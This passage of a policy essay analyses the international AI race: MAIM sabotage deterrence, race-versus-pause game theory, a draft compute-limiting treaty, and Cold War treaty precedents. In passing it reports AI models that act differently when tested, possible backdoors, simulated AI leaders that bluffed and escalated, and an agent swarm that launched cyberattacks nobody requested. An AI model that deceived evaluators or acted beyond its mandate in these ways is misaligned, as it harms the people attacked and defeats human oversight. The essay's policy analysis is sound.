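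The leader could instead pay its rivals to promise to stop building frontier AI. If it had 99 percent of world output, it could double everyone else's income by giving away about 1 percent of its own. A poor rival might find that hard to refuse. But it would have to trust the leader to keep paying after its own weapons became obsolete, so it would probably want to keep those weapons.

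## Several powers hold each other in check

The race could also end without a winner, if several powers kept one another from dominating. A rough balance already exists, since American models lead Chinese ones by only about six months and both countries have nuclear weapons. This balance would end the race only if it held when one power's AI began to pull away. If feedback widens a lead faster than copying narrows it, rough equality will not last by itself, and the powers behind will need a way to stop the one in front.

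The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

### How MAIM would work

Suppose a state discovers that its rival is close to superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it could use it to dominate everyone else. If the rival loses control, the system itself threatens everyone. The state is in danger either way, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect it to wreck the project rather than wait. MAIM turns this expectation into a threat:

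1. Each power watches its rivals' AI projects, at first through spying and later through agreed inspections.
2. It tells them what it would treat as a bid for dominance. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no people involved.
3. If a rival goes ahead, it sabotages the project, starting with small covert attacks and moving to more damaging ones if the rival carries on.
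4. The rival expects all this and does not make the bid.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how far the attacks could go, with China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader. China could hack training runs, then hire criminals to cut a data centre's cables or power supply. After that, it could assassinate leading researchers or attack data centres with conventional missiles or small nuclear weapons. The most extreme step is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of the country.

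Delaney also separates two claims that the original proposal mixed together. One is a prediction that states will behave like this, and the other is advice that they should. The prediction needs three things to be true, and Delaney gives a personal probability for each:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
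- If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

The product of these probabilities is about 25 percent. If all three were 80 percent, the product would still be only 51 percent, so even someone confident in each step should expect the prediction to fail about half the time. Delaney's numbers also imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down, which could be much worse than having no deterrence.

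### What the threat needs

MAIM can deter only if rivals can see a bid for dominance coming, recognise it as one, stop it, and convince the other side that they would.

#### Visible projects

Frontier data centres are easy to find. They cost billions of dollars, and Hendrycks and Khoja's 2025 reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, points out that the buildings are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground.

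What happens inside is much harder to see. In *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis notes that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. Models also gain abilities after training, as people find better ways to use them. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign spy agency would have to answer a similar question without that access, and its government might go to war based on its answer.

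Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is expected to persuade states to accept inspections. The MIRI essay calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to sabotage a project it cannot see, and it cannot see the project until the threat has persuaded its rival to accept inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja expect spying to come first, with inspections added once states want something more reliable. That order is plausible, but it means MAIM would be least reliable in its first years.

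#### A recognisable threshold

Fully automated AI research is a poor red line if AI takes over the research a little at a time. Critics call this the salami-slicing problem, because no single step is large enough to justify an attack. Anthropic says AI already makes most of the decisions about the direction of the company's research. No government has publicly treated this as a bid for dominance. Epoch AI's tests of models working alone suggest that it is not one, but a rival would have trouble telling whether it was.

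Abecassis adds that full automation is the latest point at which a red line could be drawn, and that nobody could respond in time if the recursion took days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

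Ambiguity of this kind is usually about the response, while the forbidden act is fairly clear. The United States does not say whether it would fight for Taiwan, but everyone would recognise an invasion. Under MAIM, rivals might disagree about whether the forbidden act had happened. The MIRI essay proposes drawing the line earlier, at things outsiders can count, such as chip production and the amount of compute in one place. That would make violations much easier to detect, but it would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI.

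#### Vulnerable data centres

Hendrycks and Khoja think states could easily sabotage frontier AI today. Security at most laboratories is lax, the hardware is concentrated in large buildings, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Delaying a project is easier than stopping it. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so after a cyberattack they can return to the last undamaged copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides continued, but more slowly.

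A delay could still be enough if it cancelled the leader's advantage, and a six-month setback would match the current American lead over China. But if each side sabotages the other equally, as in the exercises, the leader keeps its lead.

Delaney suggests a subtler method than attacking data centers, in which China plants hidden malicious code in American models or merely claims to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to trust its own AI with weapons or military planning, though it would have to do so to gain a decisive advantage. If the claim were false, American engineers might need a long time to prove that it was.

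#### A believable threat

A saboteur risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance later to the risk of nuclear war now. The United States could add to their fear by threatening massive retaliation in advance.

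States have attacked rivals' weapons programmes before, but usually when the rival had no nuclear weapons. American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1964 but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb that October. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq moved to a larger, secret programme. Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields in 2025 destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike, but the two countries were already at war. Delaney thinks that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

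Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standard of nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. MAIM, they say, is meant to stop a dangerous project beforehand, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that the saboteur does not need to be identifiable, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent regardless of who carries it out. The public case for MAIM has been less careful about this distinction. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* urged the United States to make clear that a destabilising project "will provoke retaliation".

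Anonymous sabotage also fits badly with Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal that the saboteur use early, mild attacks to tell the rival it has gone too far. The rival won't get that message from a data centre fire that looks like an accident. If the saboteur claims responsibility to get the message across, it invites the retaliation that secrecy would have avoided.

### The first-mover prize

In January 2026 an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign policy research organisation, argued that deterrence cannot stop a race for AGI because the prize for coming first is too large. Nuclear deterrence produced a stalemate, since neither side could gain by attacking. With AGI, the winner alone gets supremacy, while everyone shares the risk of extinction. Each side therefore has a reason to launch an unsafe system before its rival does. The essay calls this the "suicide region".

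*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models this idea mathematically. In a simplified version with invented numbers, AGI is worth 100 to the country that launches it first and nothing to the other. Launching costs 10, and there is an even chance that the system escapes control and does 1,000 of damage to each country.

- Launching first is worth (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 1,000) − 10 = −460.
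- Letting the rival launch is worth −(0.5 × 1,000) = −500.

Launching is a terrible choice, but it is still better than not launching by 40. The damage is the same in both sums, so it cancels out, and raising the damage from 1,000 to a million would leave the difference at 40. The paper concludes that even a serious accident would not frighten the racers into stopping, because the prize would still be there afterwards.

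All this assumes that the rival will launch no matter what the first country does. If both held back, each would get 0, far better than −460. The paper acknowledges a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable once the damage outweighs the advantage of going first, provided the two sides choose before the race begins.

Sabotage could bring that option back. A country that could reliably stop its rival's launch would no longer lose 500 by waiting, and the damage would again be a reason not to launch. The Lowy essay's pessimism about deterrence is therefore justified only if sabotage is unreliable, as the evidence about delays suggests it may be. The prize also gives the leader a reason to hurry past the period in which its rival could attack. Mazarr warns in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a country that reached superintelligence before the attack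 could block it.

A smaller prize would also help. In the example, if the winner had to give 40 of its 100 to the loser, both choices would be worth −480 and neither country would gain by going first. A promise to share is hard to enforce against a country that has just won everything, so the arrangement would have to be in place before anyone launched.

### Protecting AI projects from attack

A leader wants to avoid sabotage, and Karl Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues sets out three ways to prevent it.

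The first is denial, which makes an attack unlikely to succeed. The leader can hide its AI projects, strengthen their defences, spread them over many sites and keep spare capacity. It pays for most of this in advance, and an attacker can still look for a weak point the leader missed.

Punishment takes fewer resources for a country that already has a powerful military, since it only has to threaten retaliation. The threat has to go beyond damaging the attacker's own AI industry, because a country that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its programme to destroy the leader's. Punishment also works poorly against an attacker that expects to remain anonymous.

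Rivals have more reason to leave the leader alone if it reassures them. The leader could share technology, open its projects to foreign observers or deliberately leave its data centres exposed to attack. Mueller cites Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as an example of a state starting a disastrous war out of desperation. Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced certain defeat in the race to AGI.

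A leader can combine these approaches only up to a point, because a data centre cannot be both well protected and exposed enough to reassure rivals. Under MAIM, states would leave their AI projects exposed and avoid hardening them in ways that rivals would see as an escalation. Mazarr favours protection. Under his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, stay roughly level and make their data centres and societies hard to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise calls for the United States to be able to survive whatever the transition to AGI brings, without slowing AI or trying to win the race.

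The choice depends largely on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects many small steps, with AI advancing quickly in some fields and lagging in others, so that no single moment gives one country control over the rest. Countries would then have little need to threaten rivals' data centres, and protecting the centres well would remove a reason for war. But if one country could gain an insurmountable lead within months, strong defences would also protect its attempt to dominate the others. Its rivals could then rely only on their nuclear weapons, and as Winter-Levy and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours, the stakes of the competition depend on whether AI undermines those weapons.

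Leaders will act on what they believe about AGI's military effects, whether or not they are right. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its armed forces, but notes that companies seeking investors have strong reasons to do so. The US government has not followed this advice. Its official plan describes a race to "global dominance", which gives China reason to think that losing would be unbearable.

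### Whether a faster race would be steadier

In a volume she wrote with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives. While nobody knows what anyone else has built, each state assumes the worst and may strike before it falls further behind. Kreps compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten the dangerous period, as long as rivals could roughly see each other's progress. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to predict how an opponent would interpret a blockade or a military exercise, and so make fewer mistakes.

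Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that speed is the danger. Companies were already testing models for only days or weeks before release, though some had once waited months. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if its competitors did. Brundage also fears a "flash war" between states, in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. A state could also attack early because it thought a rival was weeks from making the state's nuclear weapons useless.

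Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, and competition works against openness, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. In 2025, Kreps thought full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better than people by the end of 2027. The acceleration at Anthropic since then fits Brundage's forecast better.

There is also some evidence against the hope that AI will calm crises. The Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research body, describes simulated crises in which researchers put three AI models in charge of decisions. All three bluffed about their intentions and escalated under pressure, and none chose to back down. A model that advises a president might behave differently from one that plays a national leader, but governments would want to know whether it does before relying on it.

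A faster race is clearly worse for MAIM. A state has to notice a rival's bid, decide what it means, try small attacks and see how the rival responds before it tries larger ones. If AI research speeds up, the state has less time for each step.

### What carries over from the Cold War

Goldstein and Salib (2025) say in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear deterrence was central to preventing total war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made deterrence work. The table compares these conditions with the situation under MAIM.

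| Nuclear deterrence | AI development |
|---|---|
| A missile launch is an unmistakable trigger | Progress is gradual, with no obvious moment to react |
| Satellites and radar show an attack coming | Data centres are visible, but their models' abilities mostly are not |
| The victim usually knows who attacked | A cyberattack or a fire may have no clear author |
| Enough weapons survive an attack for the victim to retaliate | Nobody knows what advanced AI attacks would leave intact |
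| Retaliation would almost certainly be devastating | Sabotage may only delay a project |
| Weapons do nothing until someone launches them | AI may act in ways its owners cannot stop |
| Both sides understand the danger | Few leaders have thought about it |

Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses Cold War logic. Peace held then because each side had a secure second strike, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides would plan to strike first, and on ambiguous evidence. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the temptation to attack comes from the race itself, and that rules, warnings and inspections would make it less dangerous. They are right that rejecting MAIM would not remove the temptation, but a declared policy of sabotage would also make each side more suspicious of ordinary accidents and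 failures.

Even under better conditions, the Cold War came close to disaster. In October 1962 the American navy dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine near Cuba to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on board, reportedly persuaded the captain not to fire it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the alarm was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. Someone judging whether a rival had begun a bid for superintelligence would probably have more time than Petrov did, but would not have a comparable idea of what a real bid looked like.

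Some Cold War solutions could carry over. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. The treaty is the closest precedent for MAIM's advice to leave data centres exposed, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Brundage worries about time, because the superpowers took decades to develop these habits and AI could change the balance within months.

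### More than two powers

Most writing on MAIM describes two powers, as Cold War strategists did. Three powers have three two-way relationships to manage instead of one, and the nine states with nuclear weapons have 36.

A country without frontier AI can still be dangerous to those that have it. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot hope to compete. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state in Russia's position might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not remove this danger, and might increase it by leaving Russia facing two superintelligent powers.

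A third power also makes sabotage harder to interpret. If someone damaged an American data centre, the United States would have to work out whether China or Russia was responsible, and either might want the other to be blamed. Each would also prefer the other to take the risk of attacking, so a threat that both supported might never be carried out.

The number of countries with advanced AI could also grow. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argued in 2026 that rising military budgets, closer ties between technology companies and armed forces, and a wish to depend less on foreign suppliers could help smaller producers. It named the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine as places with growing industries in AI for both civilian and military use. A collapse in the value of AI companies could help smaller producers too, by moving investment from the most expensive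 models to cheap, open ones that are good enough.

This is much stronger evidence for many capable users of AI than for many rivals at the frontier. Chatham House agrees that the United States and China are still well ahead in research, investment and compute. Smaller producers could matter in wars and markets without being able to build superintelligence or stop anyone else from building it.

### A limited race, or the end of one

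MAIM would limit the race without ending it. Rivals could still catch up and would keep trying to, since each would want to be as close as possible to the forbidden line when the arrangement broke down. In the same way, nuclear deterrence discouraged the superpowers from fighting, but they kept building weapons until the world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. According to Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals again.

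Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold off the most dangerous projects "for some years", until states can move to something they can verify. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* similarly treats MAIM as an intermediate state that would delay superintelligence by a few decades at most. The post describes two arrangements that would be more permanent.

In the first, the nuclear powers put all frontier AI development in a single data centre complex. Inspectors make sure nobody copies the models or runs a secret project elsewhere. The resulting superintelligence serves all the participating governments. States might agree to this in advance, or they might catch one state trying to gain a decisive advantage and threaten it until it joins.

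A joint project would remove the advantage of launching first, since everyone would launch together. It would also end the race between its members, as long as nobody could build a rival system outside it. But with a single project, one failure of control would affect everyone. Governments would also have to agree on what the system should do and who could switch it off. The post's version is aligned to the wishes of their administrations, which are not the same as the wishes of their people.

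The second arrangement keeps the national projects separate. MAIM keeps the powers roughly level until they sign a treaty, which superintelligent systems then enforce. Each government could check that these systems followed the treaty, and the systems would prevent any country from taking over a large part of the others. Delaney describes a smaller step in the same direction, in which the United States would build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create a new AI without that rule.

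The enforcers would be hard to check. Some current models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so a foreign inspector could not rely on good behaviour during an inspection. Each government would also worry that another had hidden a backdoor in the shared system. If researchers solved these problems, a treaty of this kind would end the race by both tests, because no country could overtake the others or gain by trying. It would also come close to Bostrom's definition of a singleton, with the treaty and its enforcers, rather than a country, at the top of the world order.

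## Governments agree to stop or slow development

Before anyone builds superintelligence, governments could also agree to stop developing more capable AI (a freeze) or to develop it more slowly (pacing). While MAIM works only if each country fears sabotage, an agreement requires that each country prefer to hold back as long as the others do, and be able to check that they are.

### When stopping is in a country's own interest

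*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. The usual objection to an agreement, that every country would cheat, assumes instead that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

The table shows what one country gets in each game, and the rival faces the same payoffs. The trust dilemma numbers come from Katzke and Futerman. The prisoner's dilemma uses the same numbers except for the 15, which is invented.

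| Game | This country's choice | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Stop | 10 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 15 | 1 |
| Trust dilemma | Stop | 10 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma | Race | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that races gets 15 instead of 10 if its rival stops, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have got 10 by stopping. In the trust dilemma, a country that races gets only 2 if its rival stops, so it should race only if it expects its rival to race.

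Katzke and Futerman base their low valuation of a solo win on two things that advocates of racing already believe: superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other state's armed forces, and governments know this. If both beliefs are right, racing alone would also bring a high risk of preventive war, loss of control and a coup at home. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would be so powerful can dismiss these dangers, but then has much less reason to race.

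The argument is weaker against a government that trusts its engineers. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds, even though it would rather nobody did. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

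Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still work. If p is the chance that the rival stops, the expected value in the trust dilemma is 10p for stopping and 2p + (1 − p) for racing, so stopping is better whenever p is above 1 in 9, or about 11 percent. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. It would rise to 50 percent if a solo win were worth 9 instead of 2, or to 58 percent if being the only country to stop were worth −10 instead of 0. Governments that fear defeat more than accidents would therefore need much better inspections.

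### Four possible worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the choice between two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each either pauses, which makes its AI safe, or races, which carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe for everyone. Four variables determine what each should do:

- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead, counting compute, research and wealth.
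- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where coming second costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. At C = 3, it is three times as bad.
- Technological uncertainty is how unsure the states are that anyone can build superintelligence, and what it would take.

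Different combinations of these lead to four worlds.

| World | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both think a catastrophe would be far worse than losing |
| Trust | Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise both race | Both fear a catastrophe, but also fear pausing alone |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | The frontrunner expects to win anyway, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
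| Preemption | Both race | The states are nearly level and fear losing more than a catastrophe |

A simplified calculation for two equal states shows how C separates Trust from Preemption. Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1). If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins but runs the 15 percent risk, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. A state therefore gains by breaking the pause only if C is below about 2.3. If the loser kept 30 percent of the prize (W = 0.7), a joint pause would be worth 0.65 and this threshold would fall to about 1.3, so sharing the benefits of AI would make a pause easier to keep.

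Above either threshold, the states are still only in the Trust world. If one state races, the other would give up its chance of winning by pausing and would still face the catastrophe, so it races too.

Doubt about whether anyone can win the race also helps governments agree, because a state that is sure it can win has more reason to race. A larger gap makes the frontrunner more willing to pause but can tempt the laggard to take more risks.

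A pause in this model only slows a state down, so a frontrunner with a large enough lead can pause and still win. The model therefore describes pacing better than it describes a freeze, under which nobody would be allowed to win.

States act on what they believe about C and W. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of a catastrophe is rising, and cite open letters and polls. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. The American government has mostly talked about the cost of losing. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). On that view, W is close to 1. With China only about six months behind, a government that believes this will race unless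 it fears losing control of AI much more than losing to China.

### A draft treaty

Countries in the Trust world need an agreement they can verify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, gives a detailed design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that held AI near its present level, possibly for decades.

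#### What it would limit

The main limit is on the compute used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, there are no restrictions.

The upper limit is low enough that nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models.

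The draft would also bar anyone from gathering more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside inspected sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second. Running at half that speed, the 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24.

These limits would weaken as researchers found better methods, because the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued for ten years, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^19, and the same 16 chips could train it in 35 minutes. The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable or help anyone evade the inspectors. Developers could still build specialised systems, such as software for self-driving cars.

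#### How it would work

Coalition countries would first find the AI chips that already exist, using supply records, mandatory reports, data on electricity use, spies and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory, which is practical because so few companies make them. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to data centres so they could tell whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant monitors built into the chips might later replace some inspections.

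Research is harder to watch because it can happen on a whiteboard. But Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could interview them. The agreement would allow medium-sized training only with approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join. Members would respond to violations first with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt the violator's project, much as states would under MAIM. This might work against a smaller country, but if the United States or China broke the agreement, only the other would be strong enough to respond, which could lead to the confrontation the agreement was meant to avoid.

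The freeze would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years, expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. A single, globally monitored project might then continue development.

#### Its weak points

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would end the United States' lead, expose some secrets to foreign inspectors and delay useful AI. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence built with methods like today's could wipe out humanity. Someone who thinks that risk is much lower would have little reason to support the agreement.

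The agreement would also leave the chips in place, so a country that withdrew could quickly start a large training run, giving the others little time to stop it. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them would lengthen this "breakout time" to a decade or more, but it would end most of the safe uses that the agreement protects.

The design may already be out of date. It controls training on the assumption that no existing model can do much AI research. If one could, Scher and colleagues say, inspectors would also have to control how people used it, which would be far more intrusive. METR found that AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that the assumption no longer fully holds.

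### The arms control "dead zone"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear facilities are visible and have few other uses, but the AI that armies and businesses use is often functionally identical, so inspectors looking for military AI would see a large part of a country's military and economic secrets. A 2020 paper by Vaynman and Andrew Coe describes the general problem that inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that they make the state easier to attack.

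Katzke and Futerman use earlier work by Vaynman and Volpe to reach a more hopeful conclusion. They agree that a treaty covering all AI would fail, but argue that a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres and that nothing in the economy would depend on it yet. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on a few sites, and states could run their military AI elsewhere.

MIRI's limit applies to civilian and military models alike, so nobody has to tell them apart. But inspectors would still need access to facilities whose chips might be processing bank records or military intelligence. MIRI's low thresholds make this worse, because every cluster of more than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, while Katzke and Futerman's proposal needs inspectors only at the biggest sites. A higher limit would expose fewer secrets but allow more dangerous models.

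Vaynman and Volpe would first make military AI easier to recognise through a cartel of leading states and companies. The cartel would set common standards for military AI, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would join because governments would pay more for compliant products, help with the cost of complying and shut out any that refused.

A cartel is easier to imagine than a freeze, because companies could profit from it. But it wouldn't stop anyone from building more capable AI, and a civilian model that could do AI research would matter as much to the race as a military one. A government could also disguise a military project as a civilian one. The cartel would be most useful for rules about weapons, such as a limit on AI in nuclear command.

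### What earlier treaties show

The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed largely over whether inspections or disarmament should come first, since either order left one side exposed in the meantime. The United States also tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific within weeks of presenting the plan, which did not reassure the Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues propose building up to their agreement in stages, so that neither side has to take a large risk at the start. This would help with the problem of who moves first, but whichever country is ahead would still have to give up its advantage.

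The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 halted a race to build battleships. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy largely stopped building them for ten years and scrapped many of those they had. The treaty limited their battleship tonnage in a ratio of 5 each for the United States and Britain, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy. It had no inspectors and needed few, because battleships are hard to hide.

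The navies then competed in cruisers, smaller warships that the treaty limited in size but not in number. In AI, large data centres would be the equivalent of battleships because they are visible, while research would continue out of sight. Japan, unhappy with its ratio, announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan began building the largest battleships in history the next year.

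The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, had no inspectors either, and a biological weapons programme is much easier to hide than a battleship because a plant that makes vaccines can also make weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

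The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because it thought the weapons had little military use. It therefore lost little by keeping to the 1972 ban while the Soviet Union was breaking it. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power would lose far more if it stopped development and its rival did not.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty added inspections, and controls on scarce materials supported the treaty. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspectors still missed Iraq's secret programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 war. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

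Like enriched uranium, AI chips can be made in only a few places, so the same kind of controls might work. But the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls threefold every year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. An AI treaty that regulated only hardware would have to keep tightening its limits.

### The pacing debate in 2026

No government has publicly proposed a freeze, but the idea of pacing development has attracted support within the AI industry. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

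They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, since competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described pacing as in everyone's interest. If the companies mean this, they face something closer to a trust dilemma than to the prisoner's dilemma in the headline. The US government could also enforce a deal between American companies, whereas no government could enforce one between countries.

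Amodei proposed a plan in September, partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including on the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought pausing had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the risk.

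The first step of the plan is to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, so they could check whether a company was keeping its promises, as bank supervisors do when they work inside a bank. Anthropic committed to this step alone. The harder steps are coordinating among companies in democracies and then with authoritarian governments.

#### What governments did

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported in September that President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown. At the Beijing summit in May, Bessent had said it was "of utmost importance" to keep the American lead and that he did not want to stifle innovation, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). The guardrails discussed there were meant to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting powerful models.

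When Xi visited the White House in September, he and Trump agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump said he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said a new dialogue on superintelligence would also let the two countries compare how they test models before release. ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

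In the same speech, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, Bessent said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week. He also expected the two governments to share best practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology.

An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding, as the Washington–Moscow hotline was meant to do, and joint work on testing might give future inspectors a common method. But neither measure limits what the two countries may build, so a country that expected to win the race could accept both without giving anything up.

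#### What Anthropic did

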